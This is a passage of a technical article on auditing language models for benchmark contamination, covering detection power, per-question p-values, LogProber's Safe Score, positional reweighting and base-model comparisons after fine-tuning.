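Suppose that e is 1, that both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the auditor accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector will then flag only 26% of the seen questions. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions of which the model has seen 100, it will flag about 26 seen questions and 45 unseen ones, so most of the flags will be wrong. But if the auditor accurately knows the average score for unseen questions, comparing it with the average of all 1,000 would detect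 the contamination about 94% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. A positive result would make the auditor fairly confident that the benchmark had leaked, but it wouldn't show which questions the model had seen.

An auditor who needs to name individual questions can turn each score into a p-value. With n unseen controls, it is

p = (1 + number of controls that look at least as familiar) / (n + 1)

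The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions. It sorts the p-values of all N questions from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q × r/N, and flags the first r questions. With q = 0.1, no more than 10% of the flagged questions should be false alarms on average, if the controls match. The procedure needs many controls. With only 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so in a benchmark of 1,000 questions the procedure flags either at least 100 questions or none.

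Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, use these tools for the opposite purpose, to select questions that none of several models has seen. Their controls are questions that all the models are known to have trained on, so a small p-value suggests that a question is clean. They judge each question by its largest p-value across the models. In a simulation with four models and a target of at most 10% contaminated questions, 3.8% of the questions selected by this method were contaminated. When clean questions were selected separately for each model and only those on every list were kept, 36.6% were contaminated.

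### How many questions an audit needs

An audit can find nothing either because the benchmark is clean or because the audit was too small to detect a leak. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for telling these cases apart in advance. If the model has seen a share α of the benchmark, the number of questions needed is approximately

m = (2.486 / (α × e))²

The constant 2.486 comes from the normal distribution and corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. For a benchmark with 10% exposure and e = 1, the formula gives (2.486/0.1)², or about 618 questions. Halving either the exposure or e quadruples the number of questions needed. At 1% exposure, the audit would need about 62,000 questions, more than most benchmarks contain.

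The next table turns the formula round and shows the smallest share of seen questions that an audit could detect.

| e | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 44.5% | 31.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 49.7% | 22.2% | 15.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 24.9% | 11.1% | 7.9% | 3.5% |

An audit can still detect smaller leaks, but less reliably. With e = 1, an audit of a 500-question benchmark would miss a leak of 50 questions about 28% of the time and a leak of 25 questions about 70% of the time.

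No one has published a value of e for the Safe Score on natural leaks, but Wei and colleagues' results for average surprise give a rough idea. If scores are normally distributed, the AUROC of 0.720 for MMLU questions planted 16 times corresponds to an e of about 0.82, and detecting 10% exposure would take about 910 questions. For questions planted once, the AUROC of 0.532 corresponds to an e of about 0.11. The audit would need about 48,000 questions to detect 10% exposure, and about 480 even if the model had seen the entire benchmark.

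These numbers assume that the auditor knows the average score of unseen questions exactly. If the auditor estimates it from n₀ controls, the required number of suspect questions rises from m to m × n₀/(n₀ − m). In the example that needs 618 suspect questions, an auditor with 1,000 controls would need about 1,618. With 618 controls or fewer, no number of suspect questions is enough.

The formula underestimated the number of questions needed when samples were small. Shihab and colleagues tried it in nine settings that had passed their checks, where it gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 questions. The chance of detection was between 1% and 74%, instead of the intended 80%. In the eight settings where they could estimate the number actually needed, the formula typically gave about 60% of that number. This is probably because the normal approximation is poor for samples this small, although they did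 not isolate the cause. The results were consistent with the formula in three runs of their SQuAD experiment, where it gave sample sizes of 208 to 371 questions. The figure of 618 is therefore a reasonable starting point, but not a guarantee.

Simulation is more reliable than the formula for choosing the number of questions. The auditor draws many artificial audits from the scores of known seen and unseen questions, runs the planned test on each, and increases the number of questions until the test reaches the target detection rate. In eight of the nine settings, the resulting sample sizes gave detection rates of 79% to 92%. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the target, so it produced no sample size. The formula gave 22 questions for that setting, and a test of that size detected contamination only 1% of the time. Simulation requires examples of seen questions, which an outside auditor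 of a closed model usually lacks.

A better score can raise e, but only up to a limit set by the model's behaviour. Let r be how many times more likely an observation is for a seen question than for an unseen one, and let ρ² be the average of (r − 1)² over unseen questions. Shihab and colleagues prove that e can never exceed ρ, and that a test with false-alarm rate τ detects contamination with probability at most

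τ + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1)

With ρ = 1, 500 questions, 1% exposure and a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit on the detection rate is about 16%. No formula for the curve could do better if the auditor can observe only the curve. If training left no trace in the curve, ρ is zero and detection is no better than chance. The limit disappears if seen questions sometimes produce a result that unseen ones never do. A model that recites a long random string published with the benchmark comes close to this, and one such result can be enough to detect exposure.

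## Misses caused by the opening tokens

A model that has memorised almost all of a question can still assign low probability to its first few words. Yax and colleagues suggest that this can make LogProber miss a leak. They offer this as an explanation for their lightest fine-tuning run, in which LogProber missed nearly every planted coding problem while CDD, the detector that uses generated answers, still flagged most of them. They conjecture that the model has too little context at the start of a question to identify the text, so the curve starts steeply even if the rest is flat. The answer is easier to recall because the whole question comes before it and provides that context.

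Yax and colleagues did not separately test whether the opening tokens caused the misses. They could have done so without any more training, by leaving the surprise values of the first few tokens out of the score. If most of the missed problems had then fallen below the threshold, the opening tokens would have been the likely cause.

### How much the opening adds to the score

Suppose that a question has N tokens, that the first k have a surprise of u nats each, and that the model predicts the rest perfectly. The sorted running totals stay at zero until the last k positions, then rise through u, 2u and so on up to ku. The area is therefore

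u × k(k + 1) / (2N)

If u is 4 nats, each opening token has a probability of about 2%. In a 30-token question, five such tokens give an area of 2.0 and a Safe Score of 0.69, so LogProber flags the question. With six, the area is 2.8 and the score is 1.03, so LogProber misses it.

| Opening tokens at 4 nats | Score at 30 tokens | Score at 100 tokens | Score at 30 tokens without sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
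| 4 | 0.29 | −0.92 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 0.69 | −0.51 | 2.93 |
| 6 | 1.03 | −0.17 | 3.09 |
| 8 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 3.34 |
| 12 | 2.34 | 1.14 | 3.67 |

The last column shows how much worse the problem would be without sorting: five hard tokens already give an area of 18.7.

In a 100-token question, six opening tokens give an area of only 0.84, and a miss takes 12 opening tokens, so the opening alone can't explain misses on long coding problems. In the lightest run, LogProber also missed a larger share of the coding problems than of the shorter MMLU questions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the opening were the main cause.

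Small surprises later in the text probably matter more. If the model gives each later token a probability of 95% instead of 100%, each one adds 0.05 nats. The 30-token question with five hard opening tokens then scores 1.01, just over the threshold. The 100-token question with six hard opening tokens scores 1.21, and the later tokens account for about three quarters of its area.

Multiple-choice questions can also have several openings, because each answer option starts a new piece of text. A 60-token question with six hard tokens at the start and perfect prediction afterwards scores 0.34. If the first token of each of four options also has a surprise of 4 nats, the score rises to 1.30.

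Some opening surprise is unavoidable, however well the model has memorised the question. A model whose predictions matched its training data exactly would give each text a probability equal to its share of the training examples. The text's total surprise would then be

ln(1 / share)

In the MMLU experiment, each planted question made up 100 of 20,000 examples, so the total would be 5.3 nats. In a 30-token question, that is too little to cause a miss unless it is spread over nearly all the tokens. For a question with 100 copies among 10 billion web pages, the total would be 18.4 nats. This gives a score of 0.61 if it is spread evenly over the first five tokens, and 1.02 if it is spread evenly over the first eight. Real models match their training data only roughly, but the calculation suggests that the opening tokens are much less likely to cause a miss after heavy fine-tuning than after a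 leak from the web.

### Why early tokens can still be good evidence

Other research treats the opening as the most useful part of a text. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PDR*, measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is the average surprise of the next token, weighted by the model's own probabilities. On several kinds of text, entropy was high at the start and then dropped sharply. They also compared newer Wikipedia passages with ones that were probably in LLaMA-13B's training data. The gap in log-probability was largest at the start and shrank as the context grew, much as Chang and colleagues had found on scientific papers.

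PDR stands for Positional Decay Reweighting. It multiplies each token's surprise by a weight that falls with its position i, using one of three formulas:

- linear: w(i) = 1 − α(i − 1)/(N − 1)
- exponential: w(i) = exp(−α(i − 1))
- polynomial: w(i) = (1 − (i − 1)/(N − 1))^α

The parameter α sets how steeply the weights fall. With linear weights and α = 1, the first token counts in full and the last not at all. The reweighted average loss is

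(1/N) × Σ w(i)sᵢ

For Min-K%, Liu and colleagues first choose the least probable tokens as usual and then apply the weights for their original positions.

The next table shows the AUROC on WikiMIA before and after adding linear weights, averaged over five models.

| Method | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.654 → 0.655 | 0.623 → 0.638 | 0.665 → 0.671 |
| Min-K% | 0.672 → 0.673 | 0.663 → 0.672 | 0.708 → 0.699 |
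| Min-K%++ | 0.732 → 0.739 | 0.739 → 0.748 | 0.736 → 0.759 |

The gains are mostly small, and Min-K% got worse at 128 tokens. Liu and colleagues found the largest average gain on paraphrased versions of the passages, where Min-K%++ rose from 0.686 to 0.733 at 128 tokens. The order of the weights matters, since on Pythia-6.9B at 128 tokens, Min-K%++ rose from 0.698 to 0.724 with falling weights but dropped to 0.610 when they reversed the weights.

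The gains nearly disappear on MIMIR, where the seen and unseen texts come from the same sources. Liu and colleagues report average improvements of 0.002 to 0.007, but these averages leave out scientific papers and forum posts, whose entropy is more erratic. With all seven sources included, the average gain is about 0.002 for each of the three methods. Min-K% lost 0.009 on both omitted sources.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives separate evidence that early text is useful. It compared 64-token excerpts starting at six positions in OLMo-7B's training examples, which are up to 2,048 tokens long. Excerpts from the beginning gave the strongest signs of memorisation. But a typical benchmark question would fit within the first excerpt, so the result doesn't show which of the question's tokens matter most.

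Early tokens can raise the scores of all texts and still help to separate seen from unseen ones. The Safe Score depends on how surprising a token is, while evidence of memorisation depends on how much training has reduced that surprise. Suppose training raises the probability of an opening word from 0.0005 to 0.02, which lowers its surprise from 7.6 to 3.9 nats. The Safe Score counts the remaining 3.9 nats as a sign that the text is unfamiliar, although the 3.7-nat drop is strong evidence that the model has seen it.

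*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of drop to detect fine-tuning data. It finds the clearest signs of memorisation at tokens where the fine-tuned model's first choice is wrong, since training may still have raised the correct token's probability. When the first choice is correct, the original model usually gives that token a high probability too, so comparing the two models reveals little. A model's first choice is often wrong for opening tokens, even in a memorised question.

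How much weight the opening tokens deserve also depends on how well the model has memorised the text. The next table shows how far the seen question's result falls below the unseen one's in two invented cases, both with 30-token questions. With strong recall, the first five tokens of both questions have 4 nats of surprise each, while the later tokens have none in the seen question and 2 nats each in the unseen one. With a faint trace, the first five tokens have 5 nats each in the seen question and 6 in the unseen one, and the later tokens have 1.9 and 2.

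| Measure | Strong recall | Faint trace |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 71% | 9.4% |
| Average loss with linear PDR (α = 1) | 53% | 11.7% |
| Area behind the Safe Score | 94% | 6.1% |

PDR gives the largest difference for the faint trace and the smallest for strong recall, while the Safe Score does the reverse. These percentages are not detection rates, which also depend on how much scores vary among unseen questions, but they suggest why the two approaches treat the opening differently. Yax and colleagues designed LogProber for questions that a model can almost recite, where the difference appears after the model has recognised the text. The differences in PDR's tests are mostly much smaller, and they are largest where the model has little context.

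### From Wikipedia passages to short questions

PDR's results on Wikipedia may not carry over to benchmark questions, because the questions differ in length, content and wording. At 32 tokens, about the length of a short question, PDR made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues had to use gentler weights (α of 0.1 or 0.5) at this length, and found no statistically significant improvement on Pythia-6.9B for any of the four methods they tested.

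Part of the early gap on WikiMIA probably comes from how the dataset separates old articles from new ones. Liu and colleagues report that unseen passages often have surprising factual details, such as dates, near the start. If the model assigns these details low probability only because the events are new, weighting the opening more heavily would improve the result without necessarily detecting memorisation. The much smaller gains on MIMIR fit this explanation, although MIMIR is also harder for every method.

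Many benchmark questions start with a stock phrase, which is little evidence that a model has seen a particular question. The useful evidence starts with the first distinctive word, which may be the eighth or tenth token. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in some of their failures. Their fixed-length excerpts sometimes cut across sentences, so an informative new sentence began halfway through the excerpt, where PDR gives tokens less weight.

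Weights based on entropy might suit benchmarks better, though nobody appears to have tried them on benchmark questions. In one of their tests on Pythia-6.9B, Liu and colleagues weighted each position by its average entropy over the whole dataset. For average loss, this gave an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.656 with linear weights and 0.651 with none. It also did better than linear weights for Min-K%, but worse for Min-K%++. They consider the method impractical because it needs the whole dataset, but an auditor of a benchmark usually has all the questions. If the questions share an opening phrase, entropy would be low during the phrase and rise at the first distinctive word.

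### Recall depends on where the text begins

A test may also miss a memorised question presented without preceding text, because recall can depend on where a text appeared in its training document. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. The training data included book excerpts of 8,192 tokens, each appearing between 1 and 128 times. The researchers then gave the models part of an excerpt and compared the continuation with the original.

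After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of 500 excerpts when prompted with only the 50 tokens that opened the excerpt. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt came from slightly further into the excerpt. Longer prompts helped, but even thousands of tokens did not fully restore recall.

The first words of the text were enough to prompt recall, and the start-of-text token was not the main cue. When Xu and colleagues retrained the smallest model so that it could not use this token, recall from the start of an excerpt hardly changed. Recall from 50 tokens into the excerpt improved somewhat but stayed below recall from the start.

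Leaked questions rarely begin a web page, because a title, an introduction or other questions usually come first. When an auditor puts such a question directly after a start-of-text token, the model receives text from the middle of a document as if it were the beginning. It may then fail to recall the later tokens as well as the first ones, so the curve stays steep throughout. The planted puzzles did not have this problem because each began its training example, which is probably the most favourable position for LogProber.

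The evidence for benchmark questions is still indirect. Xu and colleagues studied long passages of prose, and each excerpt always appeared in the same position. A widely copied question appears after many different introductions, so the model may depend less on any one of them.

Another of their experiments shows that a text can become much more predictable to a model without the model being able to recite it. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with unrelated text that varied between copies, and kept the rest the same. Even after 128 exposures, the models' continuations overlapped with the originals no more than unrelated texts do. But the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity on the true continuation was 3.6 (1.3 nats of surprise per token) for excerpts seen 128 times and 82 (4.4 nats) for excerpts seen once. A threshold of 1 on the Safe Score would still miss this exposure,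 since a 30-token question with 1.3 nats at every token scores 3.0.

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, tested how recall depends on nearby tokens and on the wider context. They trained models repeatedly on strings of random letters, which a model can predict well only by memorising them. They then kept the few tokens just before each target and either replaced or removed everything earlier. Once Pythia-1B had memorised a 1,024-token string drawn from 26 letters, it could recall the targets almost perfectly from these few tokens if random letters from the same alphabet came before them, but its accuracy fell drastically if nothing did. The amount of earlier text mattered little as long as there was some.

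The models therefore needed information about the kind of text as well as the exact words just before the target. When a question is given with no text before it, a model has neither at first. Speicher and colleagues also found almost no relation between a token's position and how early in training the model memorised it. If this holds for ordinary text, the opening is hard to predict because it lacks context, not because models learn it last.

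### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to leave the first few tokens out of the score. The auditor must still give these tokens to the model, because deleting them from the input would turn the next words into a new opening, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that recall could suffer.

Dropping the opening tokens works well for strongly memorised questions. Omitting the first five surprises lowers the score of the 30-token question with six hard opening tokens from 1.03 to −1.83. A steady unseen text with 2 nats per token drops only from 3.43 to 3.26. For faint traces, dropping tokens may remove the best evidence, which is why PDR gives the opening tokens more weight instead. A fixed cut also fails if a question begins with a long stock phrase and the hard tokens come after it. CoDeC leaves out the first ten tokens, but in CoDeC these tokens come after another text, and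 ten tokens would be a third of a 30-token question.

Reweighting keeps all the tokens, but the auditor has to choose the direction and steepness of the weights. An auditor who doesn't know how strongly the model has memorised the questions can't be sure whether the Safe Score or PDR is better. The auditor could report both, but should set a separate threshold for each and allow for the extra false alarms from running two tests.

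A trained classifier can learn to use the individual tokens instead. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gets labelled examples by fine-tuning models on chosen texts. Its classifier processes the features of each token in sequence, which improved AUROC by 0.05 over methods that combine the tokens into a summary. A classifier trained on one type of model also worked on others with quite different designs. This approach requires extra training, and a classifier trained on fine-tuned models may not recognise the fainter traces of pretraining.

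Putting the benchmark's usual preamble, such as its title, instructions or subject heading, before the question gives the model the missing context. If this halves the surprise of the six opening tokens in the 30-token example, from 4 nats to 2, the score falls from 1.03 to 0.34. The experiments on random strings suggest that even an inexact preamble could help if it shows the model what kind of text will follow.

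But a preamble also makes unseen questions easier to predict. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that added text changed the probability of memorised continuations most when the model had only a short part of the original text to work from, and less as that part grew. A preamble will therefore change the scores of short questions most. In the paper, the changes mainly affected texts close to its cut-off for memorisation, so an auditor's choice of preamble could decide whether borderline questions count as memorised. The control questions need the same preamble, and the auditor should choose it before seeing any scores.

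A preamble that contains other benchmark questions is riskier, because CoDeC and the audit by Lau and colleagues both rely on such context to disrupt recall of memorised text. Speicher and colleagues also found that GPT-2 and OPT, two older model families that number each position in the text, depended heavily on a token's exact position. For such models, a preamble of the wrong length could reduce recall regardless of its content.

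The most complete remedy is to compare each token with the tokens at the same position in matched, unseen questions. If μᵢ is the average surprise of the controls at position i and σᵢ is their standard deviation, the adjusted score for a token is

zᵢ = (sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

A negative value means that the token was less surprising than usual for its position. Suppose the controls average 6 nats at each of the first five tokens, with a standard deviation of 3. A suspect question with 4 nats at each of these positions gets −0.67 at each. The opening then counts as modest evidence of memorisation, whereas under the Safe Score it counts as evidence against.

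With 200 controls, the average at each position has a standard error of about 0.2 nats if the standard deviation is 3, but far fewer controls will reach the later positions because many questions end earlier. Matching tokens by position is also imprecise. The tenth token may be a name in one question and part of a stock phrase in another, so the auditor should group questions by template or align them at the first distinctive word. Because the adjusted scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, the auditor should average them over each question and compare the result with averages from controls that were not used to estimate μᵢ and σᵢ.

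After a suspect fine-tuning run, the auditor can instead compare the model with its base version on the suspect question. The two curves then cover the same tokens, so stock phrases and question length cause no mismatch. The auditor still needs a few unseen questions to measure the general shift from fine-tuning.

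## Misses after light fine-tuning

In Yax and colleagues' lightest benchmark run, the model again trained on each planted question 500 times, but at a learning rate of 5e-6, a hundredth of the highest they tried. It probably still predicted the questions' text little better than before.

### How far training moves the probabilities

In its simplest form, a training step measures how the surprise of a text depends on each trained parameter, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. If η is the learning rate and gⱼ is the rate at which the question's average surprise changes with parameter j, one step on the question lowers its average surprise by about

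η × (g₁² + g₂² + …)

Each copy of a question adds one training step per epoch, so the total effect at first grows in proportion to learning rate × copies × epochs. Training fewer parameters, as LoRA does, leaves fewer terms in the sum.

This is only a rough guide, because most training programs rescale the gradients, training on other texts moves the parameters in other directions, and each step has less effect once the model assigns the question a high probability. But it shows why a hundredfold cut in the learning rate can cancel most of the effect of training on 100 copies.

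The Safe Score crosses a fixed threshold only when the surprise has fallen very far. The table starts from unseen questions with 2 nats of surprise at every token and shows what happens as training lowers it.

| Fall in surprise at every token | Safe Score at 30 tokens | Safe Score at 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 5.30 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 5.20 |
| 50% | 2.74 | 4.61 |
| 90% | 1.13 | 3.00 |
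| 95% | 0.44 | 2.31 |
| 99% | −1.17 | 0.70 |

The short question's value drops below 1 after falling by about 91%, and the long one's after falling by almost 99%. Until then, LogProber classifies each question the same way as one the model has never seen.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, saw a similar lag with a different kind of detector, which follows how a model's answer forms from layer to layer. They trained the detector once and kept it fixed while fine-tuning a model on the target texts for 32 epochs, using LoRA ranks from 8 to 512. The share of texts the model could complete word for word rose from 27% at the lowest rank to 79% at the highest, while the share the detector flagged rose from 15% to 45%. At the highest rank, the detector therefore missed at least a third of all the texts even though the model could complete them word for word.

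### LogProber at the lowest learning rate

At a learning rate of 5e-6, LogProber flagged 13 of the 100 planted MMLU questions and 1 of the 100 planted BigCodeBench problems, compared with 95 and 99 at ten times that rate. Accuracy was 0.57 on MMLU and 0.50 on BigCodeBench; guessing would score 0.50 on either. Precision was 1.00 on both because LogProber flagged no held-out questions, but the BigCodeBench figure is based on a single flag.

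Yax and colleagues explain that such a low rate hardly changes how the model predicts the question's text, and they also offer a conjecture about the opening tokens. LogProber may have missed almost all of the coding problems because of their length.

The training still had a detectable effect. CDD, which uses generated answers, flagged 97 of the planted coding problems but only about 46 of the held-out ones. Both groups came from the same benchmark, so the difference must come mostly from training.

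The question text may have contained evidence that the fixed threshold missed. No held-out question scored below 1 in this run, so a higher threshold might have caught more planted questions without many false alarms. Yax and colleagues don't report an AUROC, so their results don't show whether it would have.

A negative result does not prove that a model never trained on a question. Suppose the detector never raises a false alarm, and an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model trained on the question. If the detector's recall is 0.95, a negative result lowers that chance to about 5%. With a recall of 0.13 the chance only falls to 47%, and with a recall of 0.01 it stays at almost 50%.

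The test is somewhat more reliable for judging a whole benchmark than for judging single questions. Thirteen flags among 100 suspect MMLU questions would still be strong evidence of a leak if false alarms are as rare as they seem, but one flag among 100 coding problems would not. An auditor who reports a negative result should therefore also report the lightest exposure the audit could have detected, measured by planting questions in a similar model's training data.

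### Small models and few copies

In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Omer Sela tested lighter fine-tuning on three small Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Sela drew 500 GSM8K problems at random, used 300 as ordinary training data, planted 100 and held back 100. Sela used the same split for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Sela used 100 for training, planted 32 and held back 32.

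Each planted item appeared with its answer in 1, 5 or 10 copies. Training ran for three epochs in the main comparison, so one copy meant three exposures. The learning rate was always 2e-4. Sela trained either all parameters or a LoRA of rank 8 or 256, which is 0.19% or 5.9% of the parameters for the largest model.

The table shows how accurately the perplexity of the question separated planted from held-back items in the largest model.

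| Benchmark | Copies | LoRA rank 8 | LoRA rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HumanEval | 1 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MATH | 1 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| MATH | 5 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 10 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

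With one copy of each GSM8K problem, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.75 to 1.00 as the number of trained parameters grew. Min-K% gave similar results, at 0.60, 0.74 and 1.00.

These figures are not comparable with LogProber's, because Yax and colleagues used one threshold throughout, while Sela chose the best threshold for each condition from the same items that measured the accuracy. If perplexity carried no information, this choice alone would give an average accuracy of about 0.54 with 100 items in each group, and 0.58 or more about 8% of the time. The result for one copy at rank 8 is only weak evidence of any trace. The result for ten copies is solid, since accuracy averaged 0.76 over nine random splits with a standard deviation of 0.03.

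The number of trained parameters seems to matter more than model size. At ten copies on GSM8K, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.58 with 98,000 trained parameters, 0.67 with 295,000, 0.86 with 786,000, 0.87 with 3.1 million, 0.98 with 9.4 million, and 1.00 with 25 million or more. The 0.87 result comes from the smallest model at rank 256 and is slightly better than the largest model's result at rank 8.

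More epochs can partly make up for a low rank. In the largest model at rank 8, with ten copies, training for 20 epochs instead of 3 raised CDD's accuracy from 0.51 to 0.92.

Sela's training sets were tiny, which probably made detection easier. The planted GSM8K problems made up a quarter of the training examples at one copy each and 77% at ten. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, also trained for three epochs, but with 10,000 texts and a learning rate of 5e-5. They trained all the parameters of a much larger model, Pythia-2.8B, yet average surprise separated training texts from held-back ones with an AUROC of only 0.568. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the lower learning rate from that of the larger training set.

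### Subtracting the base model's curve

Light training changes a question's surprise much less than questions differ from one another. If the base model is public, an auditor can remove most of those differences by scoring the question in both models and subtracting at each token:

dᵢ = sᵢ(base) − sᵢ(fine-tuned)

A positive value means fine-tuning made the token easier to predict. The running total of these values is the gap between the two cumulative curves. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, call the same quantity the excess log-likelihood.

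Suppose that after fine-tuning, planted questions have an average surprise of 1.80 nats per token and held-out ones 1.95, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between questions. If the values are normally distributed, average surprise separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.58. Suppose also that both groups averaged 2.00 before fine-tuning, so planted questions improved by 0.20 on average and held-out ones by 0.05. If the improvement has a standard deviation of only 0.05, its AUROC is 0.98. Typical 30-token questions would have Safe Scores of 3.33 if planted and 3.41 if held out, both far above the threshold.

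The general shift from fine-tuning can be much larger than in this example. In a test on synthetic educational texts, Chen and colleagues measured an average improvement of 0.393 nats per token on training texts and 0.331 on held-back texts from the same source. About five sixths of the improvement on the training texts therefore came from general adaptation to the material.

Averages are also sensitive to a few extreme tokens. The largest improvements in prediction were about as common in held-back texts as in training texts, probably because they came from technical terms that recur throughout the dataset. The clearest difference was at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did, where predictions had worsened less in the training texts than in the held-back texts.

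The method that Chen and colleagues built on these findings, Window-Based Comparison, counts improvements and ignores their size:

1. Slide a window of w tokens along the text, one token at a time.
2. In each window, add up the base model's surprise and the fine-tuned model's surprise.
3. Compute the share of windows in which the base model's total is higher.
4. Repeat with ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens and average the shares.

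For one window size, the score of a text with N tokens is

T(w) = (number of windows in which the sum of dᵢ is above zero) / (N − w + 1)

Average improvement can wrongly rank an unseen text above a planted one. In a hypothetical unseen text of ten tokens, the first token, part of a technical term, improves by 4 nats and the other nine get worse by 0.1 each. In a planted text of the same length, every token improves by 0.2. The average improvement is 0.31 nats for the unseen text and 0.20 for the planted one. With windows of three tokens, the unseen text improves in one window out of eight and the planted text in all eight.

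On the educational texts, the method had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.692 for the difference between the two models' averages. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method found 14.6% of the training texts, against 4.5% for the difference. When Chen and colleagues removed the reference model, the method's AUROC fell to 0.569.

Two of their other tests suggest that the method may be less useful for benchmark audits. It also weakened as fine-tuning got lighter, with the AUROC falling to 0.748 with LoRA at rank 64, 0.634 at rank 16 and 0.578 at rank 8. When they cut the texts from 512 tokens to 64, the AUROC fell to 0.606, and many benchmark questions are shorter than that. The largest windows would not fit into a 30-token question, but this matters little because windows of 2 to 6 tokens alone did almost as well as the full set.

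The method worked better on larger models. With full fine-tuning, the AUROC was about 0.51 for Pythia-160M and 0.961 for GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. The results for Pythia-2.8B may therefore understate how well the method would work on a current model.

Zhang, Shang and Li studied excess likelihood to reduce memorisation, but their measurements also suggest which token positions an auditor should examine. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the top tenth of positions held 30% to 89% of the total positive excess. When they compared models trained with and without certain planted strings, excess likelihood identified the tokens that gained most from inclusion, with an AUROC of 0.99. In another test, excess likelihood from a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models predicted the same kind of gains in a 6.9-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.48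 for the model's confidence alone.

These AUROCs measure how well the method finds affected tokens within texts, which is a different task from deciding whether a model trained on a text. They seem to conflict with the finding that large improvements are poor evidence of training, but the choice of reference model probably explains the difference. Zhang, Shang and Li recommend a reference model that already knows the subject but has had less exposure to the text, so that general adaptation largely cancels out. The ordinary base model lacks that adaptation, so technical terms show large improvements whether or not the text was in the training data.

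An outside auditor rarely has such a reference and has to use the base model instead, preferably the exact one. When Chen and colleagues replaced the exact base model with Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC fell from 0.837 to 0.774. It fell to 0.673 when they used GPT-J-6B, and they suggest this is partly because that model splits text into different tokens.

Subtraction can also miss a question that leaked during pretraining, because both models have trained on it and most of the evidence cancels. A small difference therefore suggests only that fine-tuning added little, and the auditor has to examine the base model separately.

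### What later training erases

A trace can also be weak because the model has since trained on other text. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo-7B model and gave it four copies of every question in four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. They then continued pretraining on clean text for 13% of the remaining training time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. The model no longer did significantly better than its clean version on two of the benchmarks, and it kept about 2 points of the gain on the other two.

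As a smaller model trained on fresh text, the gap in surprise between contaminated and held-out questions shrank along with the gap in accuracy. When Bordt and colleagues instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the gap in surprise levelled off above zero.

One cause is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If the learning rate γ and the weight decay λ stay constant, the share of an earlier update that remains after T steps is

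(1 − γλ)^T

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. Models in the experiments forgot even faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the formula and the models' training settings to estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. Retraining such large models to check these estimates would cost too much.

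*Train Once, Answer All* repeated the contamination experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. Four copies of a question added about 1 percentage point to accuracy, and 144 copies added 19. Bordt and colleagues found gains of 16 and 43 points from the same numbers of copies in a model of similar size, trained on about a seventh as much text per parameter. The effect of a given number of copies can therefore vary widely with the amount of other training text.

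The timing of the copies matters too. Bordt and colleagues found the largest effect on accuracy when copies of a question were spread evenly through training rather than concentrated near the end. In the Hubble models, however, text planted only in the last quarter of training was memorised most strongly. If even spacing helps a model remember, questions leaked on the web may stay memorised longer than questions copied in a single early burst, because the pages that repeat them are likely to be scattered through the training data.

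Fine-tuning after pretraining has less consistent effects. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that fine-tuning on the training problems of MATH made contaminated models forget test problems they had seen in pretraining, but usually made them better at predicting new problems. In small models, the forgetting outweighed this improvement, so they predicted the test set less well after fine-tuning.

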